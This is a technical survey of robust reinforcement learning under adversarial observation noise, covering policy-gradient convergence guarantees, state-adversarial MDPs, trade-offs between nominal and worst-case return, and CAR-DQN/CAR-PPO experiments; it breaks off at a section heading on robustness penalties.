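# Robustness and expected return in reinforcement learning: what regularisation, adversarial training and constrained methods guarantee

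## Returns, robustness and the guarantees at stake

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the program observes. Engineers often train the policy in a simulator with clean observations and then run it on real equipment, where sensors fail and messages arrive late. A policy that excels in the simulator can do very badly under these conditions.

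Robust reinforcement learning is the study of policies that keep working under disturbances such as noise. The policy that best withstands noise rarely earns the highest return without it. The common ways of making a policy robust also change the optimisation problem, and theorems about the old problem need not hold for the new one. In *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that the convergence guarantees of policy gradient methods "vanish" under penalties and adversarial training. How much could be lost depends on what those methods originally guaranteed.

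### The undisturbed problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A run begins in a state drawn from a start distribution $\mu$. At each step the policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$. The value function is the expected discounted reward from a given state onwards, and the nominal return is its average over starting states:

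$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[V^\pi(s)].$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $J$ cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. The highest achievable nominal return is $J^*$, and the sub-optimality gap of a policy $\pi$ is $J^*-J(\pi)$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the designer accepts.

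The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ is the change in expected return from taking $a$ first instead of following $\pi$ from the start.

Policy gradient methods describe the policy by adjustable parameters $\theta$ and repeatedly move $\theta$ in the direction that increases $J$. The direction has a convenient form:

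$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted fraction of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The update makes actions with high $Q$ more likely. It weights each state by how often the policy visits it, so a state the policy never reaches contributes nothing, however good the actions there are.

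Many of the bounds in this field start from one identity, the performance-difference lemma, which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, credit to Kakade and Langford. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[A^{\pi'}(s,a)\big].$$

The average is over states that $\pi$ visits, with advantages computed for $\pi'$. The identity turns a comparison of two policies' returns into an average of one-step comparisons. If the actions of $\pi$ have an average advantage $A^{\pi'}$ of $-0.01$ per step and $\gamma=0.99$, then the return of $\pi$ is exactly 1 lower than that of $\pi'$.

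### What a disturbance can alter

A disturbance can affect the observations, the actions or the model. When observations are disturbed, the policy receives some other state $y$ instead of the true state $s$, but the environment continues from $s$. When actions are disturbed, the policy sees the true state, but the environment executes an action other than the one chosen. When the model is disturbed, the rewards or transition probabilities differ from those in training. Robust MDPs address this last case by letting these quantities range over an uncertainty set.

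For observations, Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the noise by a kernel $T(y|s)$, the probability of observing $y$ when the truth is $s$. The policy that actually operates is then an average of the original one over mistaken states:

$$\pi_T(a|s)=\sum_{y}T(y|s)\,\pi(a|y).$$

An attacker is the special case in which $T$ puts all its probability on a single false state, usually within a perturbation radius $b$ of the true one. The formula shows that an attacker can only provoke actions that the policy would take at some state within this radius. If $\pi$ behaves much the same at all states within distance $b$ of each other, an attacker has little influence over its actions.

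Let $\mathcal{T}_b$ be the set of kernels that respect the radius, including the one that leaves observations alone. The worst-case return, the robustness gap and the robustness regret are

$$J_b(\pi)=\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}_b}J(\pi_T),\qquad J(\pi)-J_b(\pi),\qquad \rho(\pi,T)=J(\pi)-J(\pi_T).$$

The robustness regret concerns one particular kernel and can be negative, unlike the robustness gap, which concerns the most damaging disturbance in the set. The disturbed policy $\pi_T$ is also a policy of the undisturbed MDP, so $J(\pi_T)\le J^*$ and noise cannot improve an optimal policy's return. This argument fails when the model changes, because $J^*$ changes too. Noise can improve a poor policy's return, since random misreadings may lead it to take better actions. By the performance-difference lemma, $\rho(\pi,T)$ equals the average one-step loss from acting on the wrong observation, taken over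 the states that the disturbed policy visits and divided by $1-\gamma$.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained ten agents with PPO, a popular algorithm described below, on LavaGap, a small grid world with lava in it, and reported the median agent over 50 runs. Its score was 0.95 without disturbance, 0.92 under Gaussian noise, 0.80 under uniform noise and 0.01 under an adversarial attack. Taking scores as stand-ins for returns, the robustness regret is about 0.03 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.15 for the uniform one. The robustness gap for the attack's set of disturbances is at least 0.94, and could be larger because the set may contain a worse disturbance than the attack they found. In a second grid world, where the agent must dodge moving obstacles, the same algorithm's score fell from 0.91 to −0.49.

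### Four different promises

The word "guarantee" covers several statements in this literature, and a proof of one is easily read as a proof of another.

The weakest guarantee is convergence to a stationary point, which means that the gradient of the objective shrinks to zero as training continues. The resulting policy may still be poor. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the far end, and set $\gamma=H/(H+1)$. If the policy picks the forward action with probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ once the chain is long enough for their proposition to apply. For $H=600$ that is below $10^{-71}$, so any practical test of gradient size would end training, although the sub-optimality gap is at least 75. If the algorithm maximises the expected return $J$ minus a penalty, a stationary point of the penalised objective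 is generally not a stationary point of $J$.

A bound on the sub-optimality gap, $J^*-J(\pi)\le\varepsilon$, is much stronger, but it covers only the undisturbed environment, and a policy that scores well there can still fail under attack. The LavaGap agent lost almost all of its score under attack, although no method in that comparison had a higher undisturbed score.

With a bound on the robustness gap, $J(\pi)-J_b(\pi)\le\kappa$, the difficulty is reversed. It limits what a disturbance can take away and is silent on how much there was to begin with. A policy that ignores its observations altogether has a robustness gap of exactly zero against observation noise, and a robot that always stands still is such a policy. Put together, the two bounds do give something useful, since for every allowed kernel

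$$J^*-J(\pi_T)=\big(J^*-J(\pi)\big)+\rho(\pi,T)\le\varepsilon+\kappa.$$

The last guarantee is a certified lower bound on return under attack, a number $L$ such that $J(\pi_T)\ge L$ for every $T$ in $\mathcal{T}_b$. It is an absolute level of return for one finished policy, and computing it does not require knowing $J^*$. One method estimates $J(\pi)$ from runs and subtracts a proven bound on the robustness gap, in which case the certificate holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty. The bound may be very loose. For example, $L=0$ is always valid where rewards cannot be negative. The bound gives no information about disturbances outside the set, whether another policy would do better, or the training process that produced this one.

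### Why gradient ascent can find the best policy

For a concave function, every stationary point is a global maximum. Agarwal and colleagues prove with a small deterministic example that $J$ is not concave in the policy's parameters, so gradient ascent can get stuck at a poor policy. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. The reward is −1 for each step spent staying left, 0 for staying right, and −2 for each move between them. With $\gamma=0.9$, starting from the left, staying there forever gives a return of −10, while moving right once and staying there gives −2. Suppose the policy must go right with the same probability $\theta$ in both states. The best policy, $\theta=1$, satisfies this constraint, but gradient ascent from a small $\theta$ leads to $\theta=0$, because moving right lowers the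 return if the policy is likely to move straight back.

The trap disappears if each state has its own probability. If training starts from the policy that always goes left, staying put for one step in the right state costs 9.9 in total and going back costs 11, so the gradient makes staying more likely. As staying becomes more likely, the cost of being on the right falls towards zero and the cost of crossing from the left falls to little more than 2, so the policy learns to cross as well. This works only if some runs begin on the right. Otherwise the always-left policy never visits the right state, the gradient there is exactly zero, and the policy stays at a cost of 10.

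Bhandari and Russo's general theorem includes both conditions. It requires the policy class to be closed under policy improvement, meaning that for any policy in the class, the class also contains the policy that makes the best one-step deviation in every state. It also requires the start distribution to cover every region that an optimal policy visits. If, in addition, the one-step improvement problem has no suboptimal stationary points and the usual derivatives exist, then every stationary point of $J$ is globally optimal. In a finite MDP with unrestricted action probabilities, the one-step problem is linear, so it has no suboptimal stationary points.

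Agarwal and colleagues obtain a quantitative version for tabular policies, meaning policies with a separate adjustable probability for each state and action. The property is called gradient domination: a small gradient implies a small sub-optimality gap. With $d^*$ for the state visits of an optimal policy,

$$J^*-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_\pi J(\pi),\qquad D=\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

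The maximum on the right is the largest first-order improvement available in any direction, and it is zero at a stationary point. To prove the inequality, the performance-difference lemma writes $J^*-J(\pi)$ as an average of advantages $A^\pi$ over the states that the optimal policy visits. Replacing the optimal policy's action in each state by the one with the largest advantage can only increase that average. The gradient, however, weights states by the current policy's visits, so the proof has to change the weights, which introduces a factor equal to the largest ratio of the optimal policy's visits to the current policy's. Since every policy spends at least a fraction $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ of its discounted time in state $s$, that ratio is at most $D/(1-\gamma)$. If $\mu$ gives zero probability to a state that the optimal policy visits, $D$ is infinite and the inequality guarantees nothing,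 which is why it does not rule out the long chain above.

From gradient domination follows a rate. Projected gradient ascent, which takes a step and then restores valid probabilities, finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after about

$$\frac{64\,\gamma\,|S||A|\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}$$

updates. The result concerns the best policy met along the way, not necessarily the last one. For $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ alone is $10^{12}$, so this is better read as a proof that the method works in principle than as a forecast of training time.

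The choice of parameters matters too. Practitioners usually prefer the softmax form, in which $\pi(a|s)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta_{s,a})$, because any real numbers then give valid probabilities. The gradient with respect to $\theta_{s,a}$ contains an extra factor $\pi(a|s)$, so it is close to zero for any action the policy rarely takes, even a good one. Agarwal and colleagues still prove convergence to the global optimum for small enough steps, provided $\mu$ gives every state positive probability, but they give no rate and conjecture that convergence can be exponentially slow. They recover a polynomial rate by adding a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on very small action probabilities. Near-stationary points of the penalised objective then have a gap in nominal return of at most $2\lambda D/(1-\gamma)$, so this penalty, at least, comes with a bound on the original return. Natural policy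 gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy, has a much better guarantee. It needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return, regardless of $D$ or the number of states and actions. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$ that is 20,000 updates.

All of these rates assume exact gradients, which are available only in small models. Gradient domination also holds beyond finite tables. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, survey its use in control theory. There it gives global convergence for the linear quadratic regulator, the standard problem of steering a linear system at quadratic cost, even though that objective is also non-convex.

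### Neural networks and PPO

A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so a change that improves the policy in one state alters it in others, and we cannot expect the policy class to be exactly closed under policy improvement. Bhandari and Russo show that if the class can match the best one-step improvement up to an average error $\delta$, any stationary point has a gap of at most $\kappa_\mu\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the units of $J$, where $\kappa_\mu$ is a coverage constant no larger than $D$. The factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. The theorem also requires the one-step problem to have no bad stationary points, which is not known to hold for deep networks. Agarwal and colleagues study natural policy gradient with restricted classes and compare the result with any chosen reference policy. Their bound contains a term that shrinks with more updates, a term for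 sampling error, and a term that more training does not remove, for what the class cannot represent on the states that the reference policy visits.

Most experiments on robust policies use neither of these algorithms. They often use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, estimates advantages $\hat A$ with the help of a second network, the critic, and then makes several passes over the same batch to increase

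$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(w\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,1-c,1+c)\,\hat A\big)\big],\qquad w=\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}.$$

The ratio $w$ is the new policy's probability of taking an action divided by the old policy's. The objective stops rising once $w$ passes $1+c$ for an action with positive advantage, or falls below $1-c$ for one with negative advantage. The clipping therefore removes the incentive to move far from the policy that gathered the data and allows PPO to reuse each batch. It also means that PPO does not follow the gradient of $J$.

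Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, call the convergence of PPO "widely open" and prove part of what is missing. They show that the error of the PPO direction, compared with the true gradient, grows at most in proportion to the distance from the parameters that collected the batch. For $M$ batches with $K$ updates each, step size $\eta$ and exact expectations, they obtain

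$$\min\,|\nabla J|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta MK}+\frac{\eta^2}{6}(K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2,$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the gap at the start and $R$ and $G$ are constants of the problem. The first term disappears with more batches. The second comes from reusing data and disappears only if the steps shrink. They assume finite states and actions, a policy whose log-probabilities have bounded and smooth gradients, and clipping that is slightly simpler than PPO's own. What they bound is the smallest gradient met during training, which is a statement about stationarity. The chain of 602 states satisfies it from the first update.

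Later work analyses PPO in a form closer to the one people run. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse the policy and the critic together, with finite batches. Their guarantee covers stationarity, not global optimality, and how well the critic keeps up with the changing policy. It requires, among other conditions, a minimum probability for every relevant action and a critic able to represent the true values, and they state that the results "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO". *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves global convergence for PPO-Lite, a simplified variant that applies the clipping directly to rewards, adds a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, and chooses from a finite class of policies.

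None of these theorems bounds $J^*-J(\pi)$ for PPO with an ordinary neural network. Neural PPO is guaranteed, at best, to reach an approximate stationary point, so a robust method built on it has no optimality guarantee to preserve or lose, unlike one built on tabular or natural policy gradient.

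## Whether robustness must cost return

A problem with a single decision, where the return is just the reward, shows that robustness can reduce expected return. Two states are equally likely. In each state, the action that matches it earns 1, the action that matches the other state earns 0, and a safe action earns 0.6. An adversary who knows the policy may swap the observations, so that the agent sees each state when the other is true.

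Suppose the agent takes the action that matches its observation with probability $p$ and the safe action otherwise. If the adversary swaps the observations, the action that seems to match is always wrong and only the safe action earns anything. The nominal and worst-case returns are therefore

$$J=0.6+0.4p,\qquad J_b=0.6-0.6p.$$

The robustness gap equals $p$. At $p=1$ the policy is optimal without disturbance but has zero return under attack, while at $p=0$ its return is 0.6 with or without the attack.

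No policy gets above this line. For an arbitrary policy, average over the two observations and let $x$ be the probability of the action that matches the observation, $y$ that of the action for the other state, and $z$ that of the safe action. The nominal return is $x+0.6z$. The return under a full swap is $y+0.6z$, and the worst-case return cannot exceed it. Hence

$$3J(\pi)+2J_b(\pi)\;\le\;3x+2y+3z\;\le\;3,$$

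and the policies above reach 3 for every $p$. The adversary may also leave the observations alone, so $J_b\le J$, and together the two inequalities rule out any worst-case return above 0.6. The policies from $p=0$ to $p=1$ thus trace the whole frontier, meaning the pairs of returns in which neither can rise unless the other falls. Each 0.1 of nominal return costs 0.15 of worst-case return. A designer with tolerance $\varepsilon\le0.4$ can secure a worst-case return of $1.5\varepsilon$ and no more.

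How much return must be given up for robustness depends on the kind of disturbance. If random noise rather than an adversary swaps each observation with probability $q$, the same policy earns $0.6+(0.4-q)p$, and its robustness regret is $pq$. For $q$ below 0.4, this return still rises with $p$, so the policy that is best without noise is also best with it.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

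Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, study the same conflict in problems with many steps. Their state-adversarial MDP is an ordinary MDP with a set $B(s)$ of observations that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. These are usually the states within the perturbation radius $b$ of $s$. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. Standard models of imperfect observation fix the probability of each observation in advance, whereas this adversary chooses observations knowing the policy.

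For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of each state satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

$$V_b^\pi(s)=\min_{y\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|y)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_b^\pi(s')\big].$$

In each state the adversary picks the observation $y$ that leads to the most damaging mix of actions, counting both the immediate reward and what follows. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at $V_b^\pi$ shrinks the distance between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, so repeated application converges to the true values. This holds because, once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The adversary therefore never needs to randomise, and a single adversary is the worst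 in every state.

Evaluating a policy is thus no harder in principle than in an ordinary MDP, but finding the best policy is harder. Dynamic programming depends on being able to improve the action in one state without making any other state worse, which is possible in an ordinary MDP. In the state-adversarial MDP, the agent uses $\pi(\cdot|y)$ in every state that the adversary can disguise as $y$, so a change that helps in one of these states may hurt in another.

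### Three states with no best policy

Zhang and colleagues show the consequences with three states in a circle and $\gamma=0.99$. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. Moving from the first state earns 1, staying in the second or third earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The adversary can disguise any state as any other. Without an adversary, the best policy is to move from the first state and stay in the other two, which gives a value of 100 from every state. The table gives worst-case values, with the last row calculated from the same Bellman equation.

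| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move on with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The ordinary optimum fails completely because it uses both actions, and the adversary can always make the agent take the wrong one. The other five deterministic policies that respond to the observation fail in the same way. The remaining two are always staying and always moving on, and neither does as well from the first state as a coin toss, which works because it doesn't depend on the observation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that for some stochastic policies, no deterministic policy does as well in every state, which never happens in an ordinary MDP.

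Their second theorem is that there may be no policy that is best in every state. To be worth 100 from the second and third states, a policy must always stay there. Since the adversary can show it the first state instead, the policy must also stay whenever it observes the first state. It is then worth 0 from the first state, where a policy that tosses a coin is worth 50.

The theorems establish only that some problems have no stationary policy that is best everywhere. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) overstates this when it lists, among its key results from the 2020 paper, that optimal policies "must be history-dependent or randomized". In the two-state example, the policy with the highest worst-case return is to play safe, which is neither random nor dependent on history.

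Defining worst-case return over a start distribution also guarantees that an optimal stationary policy exists in a finite problem. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic adversaries. The return against each one is a continuous function of the policy's action probabilities, and so is the smallest of these returns. The possible action probabilities form a closed and bounded set, on which a continuous function attains its maximum, so some stationary policy has the highest $J_b$. In the circle, if the first three states are equally likely starting points, always staying is best, with a worst-case return of 66.7. If every run starts in the first state, moving on with a probability of about 0.1 is best, with a worst-case return of 60.7. Recent training methods often adopt this definition, including the one in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which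 maximises the expected return of whole runs. But the existence proof does not provide an algorithm for finding the policy, and the state-by-state improvement that would find it in an ordinary MDP still cannot be used.

Zhang and colleagues suggest history-dependent policies for later work, and in their own example such a policy nearly removes the conflict if the agent can remember its rewards. The agent first stays where it is. If it receives a reward of 1, it is in the second or third state and keeps staying, and if it receives 0, it is in the first state, so it moves once and then stays for good. The return is 99 from the first state and 100 from the others, whatever the adversary shows. Still, no policy is best from every state, because its first action would have to be right in all of them, but the remaining conflict amounts to 1 unit of return instead of 40 or more.

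Zhang and colleagues also bound the robustness gap by how much the action probabilities vary within $B(s)$. This bound motivates the penalties in the next section.

### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

In both examples, the adversary succeeds by making the agent mistake one state for another that calls for a different action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that this is rare in realistic tasks. An attack on a video game typically changes each pixel imperceptibly. A ball on the screen is visibly in the same place, so the right move is the same, and a policy that always made the right move would not be fooled.

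They formalise this with the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state,

$$B^*(s)=\big\{y\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(y,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\big\},$$

where $Q^*$ is the action value under optimal play. It contains only those permitted observations that call for the same best action as the truth. An adversary confined to $B^*(s)$ gives what they call the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP. Their main theorem is that in this model the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, in every state at once. It is deterministic and stationary, and robustness costs nothing.

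The result holds because the ordinary optimal policy takes an optimal action for $s$ at every observation in $B^*(s)$, so the adversary cannot lower its return, and no policy can earn more than that under attack. The conference version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), made the same point but explicitly assumed consistency and covered only methods that learn action values for discrete actions.

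The theorem's practical relevance therefore depends almost entirely on whether real adversaries stay within $B^*(s)$. The adversary in the two-state example does not. The best action differs between the two states, so each intrinsic neighbourhood contains only the state itself, which rules out the swap. The theorem still holds there, but for a problem without an adversary. It also holds for the circle, but there the intrinsic model only allows the adversary to confuse the second and third states, which does no harm.

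Li and colleagues reply that such states are rare. They show that if $B^*(s)$ differs from $B(s)$, then $s$ lies within $b$ of either a state where two actions tie for best or a discontinuity in $Q^*$ where the best action changes. They estimate that the volume of these states is roughly of order $b^d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the state space. This is tiny when $b$ is small and $d$ is large, and they conclude that their model applies in "any scenario where SA-MDP is used".

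The rate $b^d$ is the weak point because its proof assumes that $Q^*$ is continuous and that only finitely many states have ties. Where $Q^*$ is continuous, the best action can change only by passing through a tie, and in two or more dimensions a finite number of points cannot separate one region from another. If the state space is a single connected region such as a box, these assumptions therefore imply that one action is best everywhere apart from those points. In problems where the best action depends on the state, ties typically form a surface of dimension $d-1$, and the volume of states within $b$ of it is proportional to $b$. If such a surface cuts a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 in half, and $b=0.05$, one tenth of all states are exceptional, whereas the neighbourhood of a single tied point, measured coordinate by coordinate, fills $10^{-10}$ of the cube.

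Even a small exceptional set leaves some trade-off. Suppose the state in the two-state example is instead a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with one action right below one half and the other right above it. The safe action still earns 0.6, and the adversary can shift the reading by at most $b=0.05$. The ordinary optimum has a nominal return of 1 and a worst-case return of 0.90. A policy that plays safe whenever the reading is within 0.05 of the boundary has a nominal return of 0.96 and a worst-case return of 0.92. The trade-off shrinks in proportion to $b$. A policy may also spend much of its time in an exceptional set of small volume. For example, a controller that balances a pole by pushing left or right operates close to the surface where the best push changes.

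A better argument for nearly the same conclusion uses the size of the mistakes. Suppose that $Q^*(s,a)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. If the agent takes the best action for $y$ when the truth is $s$, and the two are within $b$ of each other, it loses at most $2Lb$ in action value, since near a tie both actions are nearly as good. By the performance-difference lemma, the robustness gap of the ordinary optimal policy is then at most

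$$\frac{2Lb}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound requires no assumption about exceptional states. For $\gamma=0.99$ it is $200Lb$, which is useful only if the radius is very small or the values change slowly. Li and colleagues give a similar convergence result for smooth environments. Their iteration for computing worst-case action values need not converge in general, but in the intrinsic model it ends up within a distance of $Q^*$ proportional to $b/(1-\gamma)$.

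The return lost to robustness depends on how much the value of an action can change within the perturbation radius. The loss can be close to zero for imperceptible changes to an image, which usually leave the true situation recognisable. But a shifted reading from a position sensor may be the correct reading for another situation, where the best action may differ.

### Average error and maximum error

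Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces fragile agents, even if the optimal policy is robust, because of the way training measures error. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates $Q^*$ with a neural network and takes the action with the highest estimate. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the equation that $Q^*$ satisfies, and training reduces the average of this error over the states the agent visits.

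The average error can be small even when the maximum error is large. Suppose a policy on the unit interval makes the right choice except in 100 slivers, each one millionth wide and spaced 0.01 apart. Without attack, a randomly drawn state falls into a sliver once in 10,000 cases, but an adversary that can shift the observed state by up to 0.01 can reach a sliver from anywhere. Li and colleagues construct an MDP where estimates can be arbitrarily close to $Q^*$ in average error, or in the average of any finite power of the error, and wrong only on a negligible set of states, yet vulnerable at every state. If the maximum error is small, only states near the true decision boundary are vulnerable. They prove a similar pair of results for policies, measuring error by a distance between action probabilities.

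A small maximum Bellman error also guarantees a small maximum distance from $Q^*$, while a small average Bellman error does not in general. But these results concern estimates that already have a small maximum error, and they do not prove that a training method will find such an estimate.

CAR-DQN, a training method for Q-networks, tries to reduce the maximum error. For each remembered transition, it searches the permitted observations for the one with the largest error, then gives more weight to the transitions in the batch with larger errors. The method approximates the theory in two ways. First, it searches only near sampled states, and it either follows gradients, which can miss the worst observation, or computes an upper bound on the error, which may be too high. Second, the update target uses the true state where the theory uses the altered one, because the environment cannot continue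 from a state it was never in.

Li and colleagues tested agents on four Atari games, both without attack and under an attack that changes each pixel by at most 1/255. In RoadRunner, the standard DQN's score fell from 41,492 to 0 under attack, while CAR-DQN with the upper-bound method scored 49,398 without attack and 49,456 with it. In BankHeist, the standard network fell from 1,317 to 22, while CAR-DQN scored about 1,350 without attack and 1,348 with it. In Freeway, CAR-DQN scored slightly less than the standard network without attack, 33.2 against 33.9, but it still scored 33.2 under attack, while the standard network scored 0. These results hold mainly for the attack radius used in training. When the attack on RoadRunner grew to 5/255, CAR-DQN's score dropped to 15,592, below the 23,248 of the earlier method RADIAL.

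One of their ablations complicates the explanation, because the search for the worst nearby observation seems to supply most of the robustness. When they kept that search but gave every transition in the batch the same weight, the RoadRunner agent still scored 36,760 under attack, and results in the other three games stayed close to the full method's. Training only on the single worst transition in each batch gave 24,540, so emphasising the worst states seems to add robustness only when the emphasis is moderate.

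CAR-PPO applies the same idea to PPO. Li and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots under six attacks, some of which train a second agent to choose the disturbances. The table gives the lowest average score under any of the six attacks for the version that searches by projected gradient steps.

| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, lowest | CAR-PPO, no attack | CAR-PPO, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
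| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 3,711 | 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,622 | 336 | 4,755 | 4,303 |
| Halfcheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 5,053 | 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 5,029 | 3,099 |

CAR-PPO improves both the undisturbed score and the lowest score under six attacks on three of the robots, but on Ant its undisturbed score falls by 6.5 per cent. The results are sensitive to tuning. On Walker2d, the lowest score under attack was 4,303 with one setting of the weighting, but 1,098 and 1,362 with the other two. This lowest score is also only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

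The theory also does not cover these experiments, because it assumes a finite number of actions and the robots choose forces from a continuous range. With continuous actions, the best action usually changes slightly whenever the state does. Few states therefore share exactly the same best action, and a state's intrinsic neighbourhood may contain little more than the state itself. The argument from smooth action values is a more plausible explanation for the small losses.

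Training can raise both nominal and worst-case return even when the frontier forces a trade-off between them, because PPO is not guaranteed to reach $J^*$ and a policy below the frontier can improve in both. In the two-state example, an agent that picks the matching action with probability 0.5, the wrong one with probability 0.3 and the safe one with probability 0.2 has a nominal return of 0.62 and a worst-case return of 0.42. Picking the matching action with probability 0.2 and the safe one otherwise raises these to 0.68 and 0.48, although the frontier is unchanged. A loss of nominal return in an experiment may likewise come from falling short of the frontier rather than from added robustness. RADIAL's version of PPO scored 2,531 on Walker2d without attack, barely half of CAR-PPO's score, and was also less robust. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points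 out that under model uncertainty, too, policies with equal worst-case returns can differ in ordinary return.

Later work uses both models. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the intrinsic model but still distinguishes natural from robust returns. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the original state-adversarial MDP, which allows every observation within a fixed distance of the true state, and studies the robustness gap directly.

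### Robustness to other disturbances

Robust training may also reduce return under disturbances that it did not cover. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared two robust methods, the regularised Q-network of Zhang and colleagues (2020) and RADIAL (2021), with an ordinarily trained network. The tests used simple changes to the image, such as shifts in brightness or contrast, blur, small rotations and compression artefacts, rather than optimised attacks. They measured the share of the achievable score lost to each change, from 0 for no effect to 1 for total loss.

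As Korkmaz varied the strength of these changes, the ordinarily trained agent often performed better than the robustly trained ones. Over a wide range of brightness shifts, it lost almost no performance, while they lost nearly all of theirs. Korkmaz attributes this to spatial frequency. Optimised attacks mostly add fine detail to the image, and training an agent to resist such detail can make it more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness.

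The evidence is less clear at fixed strengths. Korkmaz chose these strengths to damage ordinarily trained agents, and at most of them all three agents lose nearly all of their score, which leaves little room for a difference. The largest difference favours robust training. Blur in BankHeist reduced the score of Zhang and colleagues' network by a fraction of 0.003, compared with 0.983 for the ordinary network and 0.985 for RADIAL. The results support the claim that robust training reduces robustness to some natural changes, but not the general claim that ordinary training is more robust.

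The finding is compatible with the theorems, which cover only the permitted observations. But it means that nominal and worst-case return together can miss performance losses caused by robust training. An agent may keep its score in the clean environment and under every permitted attack, but do worse than before on a brighter screen. One response is to choose the permitted observations differently. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) keeps the state-adversarial MDP for evaluating finished policies, but replaces the uniform limit on every coordinate with sets that allow different amounts of change.

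## Penalties on how a policy reacts to altered observations

An adversary that alters observations can do harm only where the policy reacts to the alteration. One way to train a robust policy is therefore to penalise such reactions. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of an ordinary algorithm, $\mathcal{R}$ is a robustness penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. For PPO, $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative of the clipped objective. The agent still learns from undisturbed runs, so a penalty costs computation but no extra experience. The three best-known penalties are SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL. SA-Reg measures how much the action probabilities change, RADIAL how much the training loss could rise, and WocaR-RL how much return the policy would keep under attack.

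### Bounds in place of a search

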